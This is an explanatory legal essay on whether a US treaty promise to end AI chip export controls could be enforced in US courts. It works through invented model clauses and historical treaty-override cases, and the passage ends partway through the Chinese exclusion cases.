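# Can anyone make the United States keep a treaty promise to end AI restrictions? Later statutes, non-self-executing treaties and the courts

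## The promise to end AI restrictions and the legal forms it can take

In an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept restrictions on how powerful AI systems may become, who may build them, or who may buy the specialised chips that train and run them. So far these agreements exist mainly as proposals. Most of the proposals would end the restrictions on a fixed date, or once researchers and governments have met some test of safety. A state that accepts the restrictions will want a written promise that they will end, and will want to know whether that promise can be enforced.

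Whether anyone can make the United States keep a promise to end AI restrictions depends heavily on US domestic law. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so there is a great deal it could promise. But the President negotiates agreements, the Senate or the whole Congress approves some of them, a later Congress can pass laws that conflict with them, and judges decide which ones they will enforce. A foreign government could therefore have a signed agreement that no US official has a duty under US law to carry out.

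### Why an agreement would promise an end, and to whom

The most obvious reason to promise an end to AI restrictions is that broad restrictions would mean losing the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals foresee an end to restrictions for this reason. Some people regard the lack of consensus about that ending as an obstacle to reaching any agreement.

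Finke puts the leading US models about seven months ahead of China's. A shared cap on training would help China catch up, while US export controls on chips would hold it back, so a Chinese government asked to accept both has good reason to ask when the export controls will end. Smaller states might ask the same thing, since many of them care more about getting chips than about leading in AI. Any US promise to end the controls would be to other governments. Chip makers and their foreign customers would feel its effects most, but they would not be parties to it, and that will count against them in court.

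Finke looked for precedents in eight earlier arrangements, including the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None contains criteria that would end the whole treaty once they were met. The drafters provided mainly for states that want to leave early. START, for instance, allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It also had a 15-year term, and arms control offers reasonable precedent for such time limits but almost none for ending a treaty once it has succeeded.

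Anyone can verify that a date has arrived, but a date is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, and AI developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to advance quickly once it does. A condition tied to progress in safety research tracks the danger better but is harder to verify. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafted "relaxation conditions", under which the members would raise the cap on computing power used in training. If the members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

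Under that design, a promise to end export controls could fail in two ways. The United States could withdraw on four months' notice, which would end the promise before it fell due. The treaty could also expire, which normally releases the parties from further performance. When an ordinary arms limit expires, each side regains its freedom without anyone having to act. Lifting export controls takes an official act, and a careless drafter could easily make that act due on the day the treaty expires, when the promise would lapse. The duty to lift the controls therefore has to outlast the limits it was exchanged for.

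The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies catastrophic risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Its enforcement tools include export controls on chips, and its rewards for joining include access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A promise to lift chip controls later would offer much the same reward, but with a delay.

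The restrictions would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Finke quotes several of their conditions for ending them, including an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligent AI are effective, and a globally monitored development project. These may be the right conditions, but they would be hard to litigate. A judge could easily tell whether a fixed end date had passed, but has no obvious way to determine whether a scientific consensus has been established.

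### What exists in late 2026

No known AI agreement in force contains a binding promise to end restrictions. The United States and China have agreed to much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

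The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's version used "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two versions side by side.

In November the leaders met again, in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

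That same week, however, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. These accounts mention no end date for any of the controls.

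### The model clause

With no real text to examine, it helps to have an invented one:

> From 1 January 2032 the United States shall cease to restrict exports of AI chips to parties certified as compliant.

This model clause is not taken from any treaty, draft or negotiation. The date is five years after the start of 2027, matching the term Finke recommends. The clause uses "shall" instead of "intends to" because "shall" indicates a legal duty rather than a hope.

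The clause binds "the United States" without naming the official who must act. In practice, the work would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Besides setting a date, the clause requires a party to obtain a certificate first, but it does not specify who issues it. It also does not mention courts or the companies that would buy and sell the chips.

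### Four forms of promise

The United States could make this promise in four ways, with the same wording in each. Most of what follows about them comes from *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy.

The President may ratify an *Article II treaty*, named after the article of the Constitution that provides for it, only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. The House of Representatives has no vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the President must either accept them or decline to ratify the treaty. The United States has usually made arms control agreements this way. When the Senate consented to several arms treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting US armaments "in a militarily significant manner"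 only as Article II treaties. Nobody has yet had to decide whether a cap on AI training limits armaments.

A *congressional-executive agreement* needs a statute passed by ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress can pass the statute in advance, as it did in 2018 for agreements on sharing electronic data, or after the signature, as it did for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA. A close precedent for an AI agreement is the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year stopgap limiting American and Soviet strategic offensive arms, which Congress approved by statute. This form has a practical advantage for the model clause because the statute that approves the promise can also amend the export control law that conflicts with it.

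A *sole executive agreement* rests on the President's own constitutional powers, and nobody else approves it. Presidents have used the form to settle financial claims against foreign governments and, in 1973, to end US participation in the Vietnam War. It works best where the Constitution gives the President clear authority. It is poorly suited to export controls, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Mulligan writes that it is unclear whether courts would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposed and that the President had doubtful authority to make.

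Some scholars defend a looser test, under which the President may conclude an agreement without specific authorisation if existing law already allows the President to perform it, no statute has to change, and Congress has not expressly objected. The Obama administration made a similar argument for the Paris Agreement. The model clause might pass this test, since Congress has delegated wide power over chip exports to the executive branch. Critics reply that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. A 1961 arms control statute is another obstacle, because it generally forbids the executive to commit the United States to militarily significant arms limits without a treaty or further legislation. Lifting chip controls would not limit anyone's arms, but the clause would be part of a larger bargain that might do so.

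A *non-binding commitment* creates no duty under international law, and the executive branch claims the power to make one without asking Congress. A famous example is the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 states made pledges on borders and human rights. The accords still mattered politically. The US–China understandings of September and November 2026 look like commitments of this kind, because an agreement to exchange views contains little that either country could breach.

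Article II treaties are now the exception. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which include congressional-executive agreements, sole executive agreements and agreements made under an earlier treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited statutes most often as the authority for executive agreements in its recent public reports, and earlier treaties least often. Non-binding commitments have no comparable count, although a Senate committee found in 2022 that they had proliferated.

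Courts have done little to limit the choice of legal form. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether congressional-executive agreements are constitutional. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the question was not one for judges to decide. A US court is therefore unlikely to strike down the promise for taking the wrong form, but it is also unlikely to confirm to a foreign negotiator that the form was right.

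### What Congress gets to see

Disclosure is the main check on agreements that bypass the Senate. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. Under amendments Congress passed in 2022, the Secretary must report every month, explain the legal authority for each agreement, and include non-binding instruments that could significantly affect US foreign policy. The State Department must also publish most of the texts.

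A President who made the model clause as a political promise would therefore ordinarily have to show it to Congress. Congress might learn little from the explanation of legal authority. Through July 2026 the Department gave the same general statement, that the President represents the nation in foreign affairs, for every non-binding instrument it published, including a memorandum of understanding with Iran and a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI.

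Some AI promises could fall outside the Act. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but appears to contain no explicit requirement to write down non-binding ones. If Trump and Xi reached their November understanding on military AI only orally, Congress may have no clear right to a text. The Act also does not require Congress to approve what is disclosed, so if Congress objected to a non-binding promise to end chip controls, it would still need a new statute to stop the President from acting on it.

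### International duties and domestic courts

The first three forms bind the United States under international law. If BIS were still refusing licences for certified parties in 2033, the United States would be in breach. It could not use its own statutes as an excuse, a rule set out in Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch generally treat it as reflecting customary law on many matters. The injured state could protest, retaliate within legal limits, or go to arbitration if the agreement provided for it.

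None of that obliges a US judge to act. A treaty gets its force in domestic law from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties together "the supreme Law of the Land". The clause was aimed largely at the states, several of which had ignored the 1783 peace treaty with Britain, and it plainly puts treaties above state law. It does not rank treaties against federal statutes. Courts have treated the two as equals, and when they conflict, courts apply whichever took effect last, under the later-in-time rule.

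A treaty provision ranks equally with a federal statute only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it on ratification without a further statute. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States under international law, but it gives nobody an enforceable right at home until Congress passes implementing legislation. Executive agreements may rank equally with statutes, depending on their type, but non-binding commitments never do.

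The same sentence about 1 January 2032 could therefore be law that a federal court would enforce, an international duty that no US court would enforce, or a statement of good intentions. Finke expects signatories to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. If that is right, a promise that judges would also enforce is worth noticeably more than one they would not, and a government making concessions in return should find out beforehand which it is getting.

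### What a court would ask

A court will hear a case about the clause only if the plaintiff has *standing* and a *cause of action*, and the case does not raise a *political question*. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would redress. A cause of action is a legal right to bring a particular kind of claim to court. A political question is a dispute that courts decline to decide because the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the President.

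Plaintiffs in foreign affairs cases often fail on standing. In August 2026, however, a federal district court allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, to sue the State Department for publishing international agreements late or not at all. The court reasoned that the Case-Zablocki Act entitles the public to the texts, so going without them is an injury. On that theory, a plaintiff might obtain the text of a promise to lift chip controls, but not a court order enforcing it.

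Suppose, then, that 1 January 2032 has passed, the controls are still in place, and somebody sues. The court would work through roughly the following questions, and on most of them a wrong answer ends the case:

1. Does this plaintiff, whether a chip maker, a foreign buyer, a foreign government or a member of Congress, have standing?
2. Is the dispute a political question?
3. Does any law give this plaintiff a cause of action?
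4. Does the clause have the force of domestic law, either because it is self-executing or because Congress has implemented it?
5. Has Congress since passed a statute that conflicts with it?
6. Has the promise fallen due, which means deciding whether the party holds a valid certificate and whether a licensing requirement counts as a restriction?
7. What could the court order: a licence, a fresh decision by BIS, money, or only a declaration that the United States is in breach?

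## How a later statute overrides a treaty

Congress can remove the model clause from domestic law by passing an ordinary statute, without the treaty partner's permission or a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the clause took effect in 2027 and Congress extended the chip controls in 2031, a US court would normally apply the 2031 statute, even though the United States would be in breach of the treaty from the following January. A plaintiff would have the best chance if Congress had extended the controls without making clear that it meant to break the promise.

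### Two tax disputes of the 1880s

In 1882 Congress began charging shipowners fifty cents for every foreign passenger they landed, to pay for regulating immigration and for the care of immigrants in distress. That October the Dutch ship *Leerdam* reached New York with 382 such passengers. The firm handling the ship paid $191 under protest and sued to get it back, arguing among other things that the charge violated US treaties with friendly nations. The U.S. Supreme Court, in the *Head Money Cases* (1884), ruled against the firm. The justices doubted that the charge violated any treaty, since New York had long enforced similar laws without a foreign government complaining. But they chose to decide the point on broader grounds:

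1. A treaty is primarily a compact between nations, and its enforcement depends on their interest and honour. If those fail, the injured nation can negotiate, claim redress or, in the end, go to war. Courts have no part in this.
2. A treaty may also give private people rights of a kind that courts can enforce, such as a foreigner's right to inherit property.
3. The Constitution puts such provisions in the same category as acts of Congress, because it names both as supreme law of the land.
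4. Congress can repeal or amend its own acts, and nothing in the Constitution makes a treaty any harder to repeal.
5. Nor does the way treaties are made give them a higher rank. The President and the Senate make a treaty, while the President, the Senate and the House make a statute. If the extra chamber makes any difference, it favours the statute.
6. Therefore a treaty, so far as courts can apply it at all, is subject to whatever Congress later enacts.

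The justices added that Congress has the power to declare war, and that a declaration usually suspends or ends the treaties between the two sides. Most critics of the rule attack the third and fourth steps, in which the Court inferred that treaties and statutes are equal because the Constitution does not rank one above the other.

Four years later, some New York merchants tried to recover $21,936 in duties on sugar from the Dominican Republic. An 1867 treaty entitled Dominican goods to duties no higher than those on any other country's, and Hawaiian sugar entered free under a treaty with the Hawaiian king. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court first held that the duties did not break the Dominican treaty, because Hawaii had given concessions in return for its exemption. The court then gave a second answer, which it called complete in itself. Congress had passed the tariff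 act after the treaty and had made no exception for any country. When a statute and a self-executing treaty provision conflict, "the one last in date will control the other". Both express the will of the same sovereign, and the courts' duty is to give effect to "the latest expression of the sovereign will".

The government would probably have won both cases without this rule, but that has not weakened it. The legal database OpenJurist counts 730 later decisions that cite *Whitney*, 49 of them by the Supreme Court, and lists none that treats it negatively.

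### Working through a conflict

If the model clause is non-self-executing, the rule does not apply, because a court can enforce only the 2031 statute. Implementing legislation would give courts something to enforce, but Congress can amend or repeal it like any other legislation, as the Court noted in *Whitney*. The test for self-execution, which now comes mainly from *Medellín v. Texas*, is a separate problem, and this section assumes for now that the clause passes it.

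The court must then find that the statute and the treaty really conflict, and judges avoid that finding where they can by reading statutes to fit existing treaties. This canon of interpretation is named after the *Charming Betsy*, the ship in an 1804 Supreme Court case. *Cui Bono Fuisset* (Schafroth 2021), a history of clashes between tax treaties and tax statutes, recounts that Congress had banned trade between US residents and residents of French territories. The Court held that the ban did not authorise a capture that would violate international rules on neutrality, because a court should not read an act of Congress to violate the law of nations "if any other possible construction remains". If a statute in 2031 required BIS to maintain "effective controls" on AI chips, a judge could similarly conclude that effective controls need not cover certified parties.

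The canon refers to the law of nations, which is broader than the law US courts can enforce. A lawyer could therefore argue that the canon should influence how a judge reads the 2031 statute even if the clause is non-self-executing. This argument would help only where the statute's wording was ambiguous, and it would not give anyone a right to sue under the clause.

If no reading removes the conflict, the court compares the dates on which the treaty and the statute took effect, not the date on which a promise falls due. A treaty clause in force since 2027 is therefore older than a 2031 statute, even if nobody has to perform the clause until 2032.

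In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court let a later statute prevail over a treaty. Virginia had sentenced Angel Breard, a Paraguayan citizen, to death for murder. The officers who arrested him had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. (This is a different treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.) Breard first raised this failure in federal court in August 1996. Earlier that year, Congress had passed a law that generally denied an evidentiary hearing to prisoners who brought treaty claims without having developed the facts in state court. The Supreme Court ruled against Breard on the day Virginia planned to execute him, and gave two reasons. First, he had raised the claim too late under ordinary procedural rules, which the convention largely leaves to each country. Second, the 1996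 statute limited what he could obtain under the convention, because it was newer than the convention, which had been in effect since 1969.

The 1996 law restricted how a person could prove a violation of the right to consular help but left the right itself intact. The restriction applied to an arrest made years earlier. Congress could likewise keep the promise in the model clause and narrow the procedures for challenging BIS.

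### When the treaty is newer

In theory, a later self-executing treaty also overrides an earlier statute. If Congress does nothing after 2027, a self-executing model clause would therefore override the older export control statute, ECRA, wherever the two conflict. Judges have often stated this rule but have very rarely decided a case by it. The main example involves a cargo of liquor during Prohibition.

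A tariff act of 1922 authorised the Coast Guard to board and search ships within 12 miles of the coast. In 1924 the United States agreed with Britain that the limit for British ships suspected of smuggling liquor would be the distance the ship could travel in an hour. In November 1930 the Coast Guard boarded the *Mazel Tov*, a British ship that could travel no more than 10 miles an hour, 11½ miles from land. It found undeclared liquor, and customs officials imposed a penalty of $14,286.18 on the master. The statute allowed the search, but the treaty did not. Congress had re-enacted the search provision word for word earlier in 1930, so the statute was now more recent than the treaty.

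The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless held in *Cook v. United States* (1933) that the government had no power to make the seizure. The treaty was self-executing, and in 1924 it had narrowed the 1922 statute for British ships. Re-enacting the old words in 1930 did not widen the statute again, because a later statute abrogates a treaty only if Congress has "clearly expressed" that purpose. The Court noted that neither the committee reports nor the debates of 1930 mentioned the treaty. Officials had also been applying the old provision subject to the treaty before Congress re-enacted it. The 12-mile rule remained in force for ships that no treaty protected.

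This is encouraging for the model clause. ECRA gives officials power to control exports, and a court could hold that the clause limits that power for certified parties, just as the 1924 treaty limited the Coast Guard's. But *Cook* is the only case in which the Supreme Court has held that a later treaty supersedes a statute, according to *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, an essay by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Scholars cited in the essay suspect that courts are deferring to Congress because both chambers pass statutes, while only the Senate consents to treaties.

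Some commentators doubt that the Court applied its own rule correctly. Justia's annotated Constitution, *Treaties as Law of the Land*, points out that the 1930 act should have prevailed on dates alone. It suggests that Prohibition's unpopularity and a wish to avoid a quarrel with Britain may have influenced the justices. The Federal Judicial Center adds that the Solicitor General had asked the Court to rule for the ship, which would further weaken the case as a precedent. However, the Court's opinion records the government arguing that the treaty had not changed the statute and that, if it had, the re-enactment had undone the change.

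According to Justia, the House has always insisted on legislation to carry out treaties that alter tariffs, and the Senate has agreed. A treaty partner relying on *Cook* to displace US export law would therefore have one good precedent in its favour but a long practice against it in a related field. Careful drafters would at least name ECRA in the treaty, because the Supreme Court, in a 1902 deportation case described by the Federal Judicial Center, required clear words before it would find that a treaty had displaced a statute or a statute had displaced a treaty.

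### How clearly Congress must speak

Two cases about the United Nations (UN) show how much can depend on a judge's view of what Congress intended. The statutes in the two cases used almost the same words, but only one overrode a treaty duty.

In 1966 the UN Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, ordered member states to stop trading with Southern Rhodesia, and the President made it a crime to break the embargo. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which provided that, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", the President could not ban imports of a strategic material from a non-Communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from Communist ones. The Soviet Union had supplied 60 per cent of US metallurgical chromite in 1970, so Rhodesian chromite could be imported again, and the government issued a general licence for it.

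The plaintiffs who sued to stop these imports included Representative Charles Diggs and people unable to return home to Rhodesia. They accepted that Congress could override a treaty but argued that it had not done so here, because the President could obey both laws by banning Soviet chromite too, or by taking chromite off the list of strategic materials. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) because both options raised sensitive questions of foreign policy and defence, which the judges refused to decide for the President. The judges also said there could be "no blinking the purpose and effect" of the amendment, and that no member who voted on it had doubted that it would put the United States in breach.

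The second statute was the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987, which prohibited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) from keeping an office in the United States "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The Justice Department sued to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN in New York. But the United States had promised in the 1947 Headquarters Agreement not to impede people whom the UN had invited. In *United States v. PLO* (1988), Judge Edmund Palmieri of the federal district court in New York refused to close the mission. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* reprints the decision.

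Palmieri accepted that Congress could have overridden the agreement but found that it had not done so clearly enough. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the agreement. Its opening words covered any contrary "provision of law", but elsewhere in the same legislation Congress had written "United States law (including any treaty)". Most members of Congress who discussed the subject had denied any conflict, and none had clearly said that the Act should override the agreement. The Act could also serve a purpose without applying to the mission, because the government could use it against other PLO offices. The government decided not to appeal.

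While Congress was considering the bill, the State Department warned it in writing that the bill would supersede the agreement in domestic law. Congress passed the bill anyway. Palmieri treated the warning as a reason to expect clearer words, but a less sympathetic judge could equally have treated it as evidence that Congress knew the bill would have that effect.

Lawyers draw two rules from such cases. Under the weaker rule, courts look for clear intent only when choosing between possible readings of a statute. If the statute can have only one meaning, and that meaning conflicts with the treaty, the statute wins. Under the stronger rule, the court must also be satisfied that Congress meant to displace the treaty, even when the conflict is unavoidable. The stronger rule appears in § 115 of the Third Restatement of foreign relations law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute,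 a private body of lawyers and judges. Palmieri quoted it with emphasis. The institute covered these conflicts again in § 309 of its Fourth Restatement, but that has not settled the question.

The Supreme Court has also not settled whether Congress must clearly express its intent to override a treaty. In a 1984 case about lost air cargo, the Court repeated the "clearly expressed" requirement from *Cook*. But in *Breard*, 14 years later, it applied the newer statute without asking whether Congress had meant to cut back the consular convention. It quoted an earlier opinion that a later statute "renders the treaty null" to the extent that the two conflict.

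### What remains between governments

An override changes only the law that US judges apply. The United States is still in breach of its obligations to other countries, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a country from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Without that rule, a government could escape a treaty by having its legislature pass a conflicting law. The executive branch generally accepts the convention as stating customary law, but Mulligan cites testimony that the Senate thinks it departs from custom in important respects.

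The partner would first complain. The Court in *Whitney* advised a dissatisfied nation to take the matter to the President and adopt whatever other measures it thought essential, because US courts could not help. In modern practice those measures include demanding compensation and taking proportionate countermeasures, such as withholding a benefit the partner owes the United States under another agreement. If the breach is serious enough, Article 60 of the convention also allows the other side to suspend or end a two-party treaty. If the treaty has many parties, the others can suspend or end it together, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state that broke it.

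Suspension is an awkward remedy for a broken promise to end chip controls. If the limits on AI training have already expired by January 2032, the partner has done what it promised and has nothing left to withhold. If the limits are still in force, the partner can retaliate only by abandoning them, which would bring back the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce. A partner worried about this would want the United States to lift the controls in stages while the limits were still in force.

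An arbitration clause would help, provided that the United States took part in the arbitration. The Headquarters Agreement had such a clause, and in April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that the United States was bound to arbitrate the dispute over the PLO mission. Judge Palmieri refused to order arbitration. He held that the executive decides how the country honours its treaty obligations, and that a court compelling arbitration would be making foreign policy. A UN declaration also failed to stop embargoed imports from Rhodesia. In February 1972 the Security Council declared that laws allowing them were contrary to states' obligations, but the plaintiffs in *Diggs* were still trying to stop the imports that autumn.

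### Whether the later statute should win

Critics of the rule start with the text of the Constitution. Article VI does not say how treaties rank against federal statutes, so Penner (2007), in *Changing the Balance of Power*, looks to other clauses and to the framers' understanding of the treaty power, and concludes that treaties deserve more weight. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, also thought the Court had misread the article. According to Schafroth, Henkin found no evidence that its drafters meant to make treaties and statutes equal.

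Article VI lists the Constitution, statutes and treaties together, but it recognises only those statutes that Congress makes "in Pursuance" of the Constitution. It has no similar words placing treaties above or below statutes. This weakens the objection that, if all the listed laws were equal, a statute could override the Constitution, which nobody believes.

Several founders regarded treaties as more durable than statutes. John Jay argued in *The Federalist* that a treaty is a bargain, and that no nation would make one that bound it absolutely but bound the United States "only so long and so far as we may think proper". Alexander Hamilton later described the treaty power as a power to make exceptions to the power of legislation. But in 1796 James Madison argued that when a treaty depends on Congress for its execution, the House may decide for itself whether carrying it out is wise. Justia's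 annotations conclude that later developments proved Madison right.

Penner proposes a "treaty-trump" presumption, under which a treaty prevails over a later statute unless Congress clearly states that it intends to abrogate the treaty. This is close to the stronger version of the clear-statement rule, and courts could adopt it without overruling much precedent.

In a tax treaty, each country gives up some of its right to tax in return for the same concession from the other. Schafroth argues that courts have tended to equate sovereignty with the power to tax, when it also includes the power to give up a tax in exchange for a partner's commitment. On that view, a court that mechanically applies the later law may damage the national interest it thinks it is protecting. The same argument applies to export controls, because the United States exercises sovereignty both when it restricts chip sales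 and when it agrees to lift the restriction in return for limits on another country's AI.

The defence of the rule is mainly democratic. In *Taylor v. Morton* (1855), in the Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, importers of Russian hemp relied on a treaty to claim the lower tariff that Congress had set for Indian hemp. Justice Benjamin Curtis ruled against them, holding that Congress may repeal a treaty as domestic law if the subject falls within its legislative power. Otherwise, as the Federal Judicial Center summarises the reasoning, Congress would need a foreign nation's consent to legislate on matters that the Constitution entrusts to Congress. The *Head Money* argument about the House also supports the rule. If treaties outranked statutes, a President and 67 senators could prevent every later Congress from legislating on foreign commerce, without a vote in the House, which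 is elected every two years.

This defence is strong for an Article II treaty about chip exports, since the House would have had no say in the promise. It is weaker for a congressional-executive agreement, because the House has voted for both the promise and its repeal. Defenders must then rely on the separate principle that one Congress cannot normally bind the next. Jay's point about bargains holds whoever is right about the Constitution, because a foreign government that reads the case law will give up less in exchange for an American promise.

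Institutions also have their own reasons for favouring the treaty or the statute. Reuven Avi-Yonah, who has written a qualified defence of US practice on tax treaties, notes that the Treasury and the courts tend to play down conflicts between the two and to require explicit words from Congress for an override. The congressional tax committees prefer to emphasise overrides because they want to keep their authority over tax law (quoted in Schafroth). Chips would probably produce a similar split, with the State Department defending the treaty and the committees that wrote the export controls defending the statute.

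### The model clause against a statute of 2031

Imagine that in 2031 Congress enacts this sentence, which is as invented as the model clause itself:

> BIS shall continue to require a licence for every export of AI chips until 31 December 2036.

On 2 January 2032 a US manufacturer applies for a licence to sell chips to a buyer in a certified country, and BIS refuses. If the manufacturer can sue and the clause is self-executing, its best argument would be that the two laws are compatible. Congress has required a licence but has not told BIS to refuse one, so BIS can obey both laws by granting licences to certified parties as a matter of course. Having to fill in a form is arguably a restriction, but a judge trying to reconcile the two laws might well accept it as a small one.

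The manufacturer would also cite *Cook*, since Congress would again have extended a control without mentioning the treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the liquor treaty had been limiting searches for six years by 1930 and officials had adapted to it, so Congress could plausibly have re-enacted the search power as it then stood. In 2031 the model clause would not yet have limited anything. The government would argue that if Congress extended the controls to 2036 only a few months before they were due to end, it could only mean to override the treaty, and that the court should follow *Diggs*.

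A harsher statute would leave less room for argument. If Congress ordered BIS to *deny* every licence for exports to China, and China held a valid certificate, no reading could satisfy both the statute and the treaty. The manufacturer could then win only if the court adopted the stronger version of the clear-statement rule. Palmieri's decision would support the manufacturer, but he was a single trial judge, and other courts need not follow him. The manufacturer would also have to explain what the statute was for if it did not apply to China. A ban on exports to every country would be easier to limit, because it would still apply to countries without certificates.

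Whether the controls survived in court would depend heavily on what members of Congress had said. Politicians seldom like to announce that they are breaking a treaty, so they might say instead that China's certificate was defective, or that a licensing system had never counted as a restriction. Statements like these helped save the PLO mission because they suggested that Congress had not chosen to breach the treaty. Members who wanted the controls to survive would do better to admit that they were breaking the promise, as supporters of the Byrd Amendment more or less did.

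Even if the manufacturer won, Congress could respond with a more explicit statute, as it did in 1888 after the Supreme Court had read a Chinese exclusion law narrowly to protect treaty rights.

Now suppose that Congress had started with plain words:

> Notwithstanding any treaty or other international agreement, BIS shall deny every licence for the export of AI chips to China until 31 December 2036.

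The manufacturer would almost certainly lose. The conflict is unavoidable, the statute is newer, and Congress has expressly mentioned treaties, which is what Palmieri found missing in 1988. Naming the AI treaty would remove any remaining doubt. The reference to other agreements would cover a promise made by executive agreement, though it may not be essential. Mulligan cites a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held that the word "treaty" in a statute also covered executive agreements.

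## Three promised openings that Congress blocked or delayed

Congress has gone back on American promises about Chinese labourers, fuel for an Indian nuclear power station and Mexican trucks. The trucking promise is closest to the model clause, because it set dates on which a restriction would end. In the Chinese case, a temporary restriction became permanent, and in the Indian case Congress added a condition to a fifteen-year-old agreement.

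### Chinese exclusion, 1882 to 1943

In 1868 the United States and China signed a treaty that welcomed free migration between them and promised Chinese residents the same privileges as the citizens of the most favoured nation. The promise soon became unpopular in the American West. In 1879 Congress voted to limit each ship to fifteen Chinese passengers, but President Rutherford Hayes vetoed the bill because it violated the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chinese Immigration and the Chinese Exclusion Acts*. Hayes then sought a new treaty. The 1880 text, published with the U.S. statutes, allowed the United States to "regulate, limit, or suspend" the arrival of Chinese labourers but not to prohibit it absolutely. Labourers already in the country could still come and go freely.

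Neither treaty said when a suspension had to end. In 1882 Congress set the length itself, suspending the immigration of Chinese labourers for ten years. Labourers already living in the United States could get a certificate before travelling abroad, and the Act said the certificate "shall entitle" its holder to return.

In 1884 Congress made the certificate the only acceptable proof of a labourer's right to return, which threatened to shut out people who had left before certificates existed. One of them, Chew Heong, sailed for Honolulu in June 1881 and came back in September 1884. He won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two, as Salyer (2006) recounts in *Chew Heong v. United States*. The majority found no clear statement that Congress meant to break the treaty, so it read the Act as not requiring a certificate that Chew Heong could not have obtained. His lawyer estimated that about 12,000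 labourers had left before certificates became available.

Congress responded with harsher legislation (Library of Congress, 2023). In October 1888 it passed the Scott Act, which cancelled every certificate and barred Chinese labourers who were abroad from returning. The act stranded about 20,000 certificate holders, according to Immigration History's *Chae Chan Ping v. United States (1889)*. The Chinese minister in Washington protested to the State Department, which ignored him (Seton Hall University's *The Supreme Court upheld the discriminatory Scott Act*).

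Chae Chan Ping had lived in San Francisco since 1875 and left for China in June 1887 with a valid certificate. He was on a steamship home when Congress passed the Act, and he reached San Francisco a week later. His lawyers argued that the certificate was a contract. They said the United States had offered re-entry to any resident labourer who met its conditions before leaving, that he had accepted the offer by meeting them, and that Congress could not then cancel the contract.

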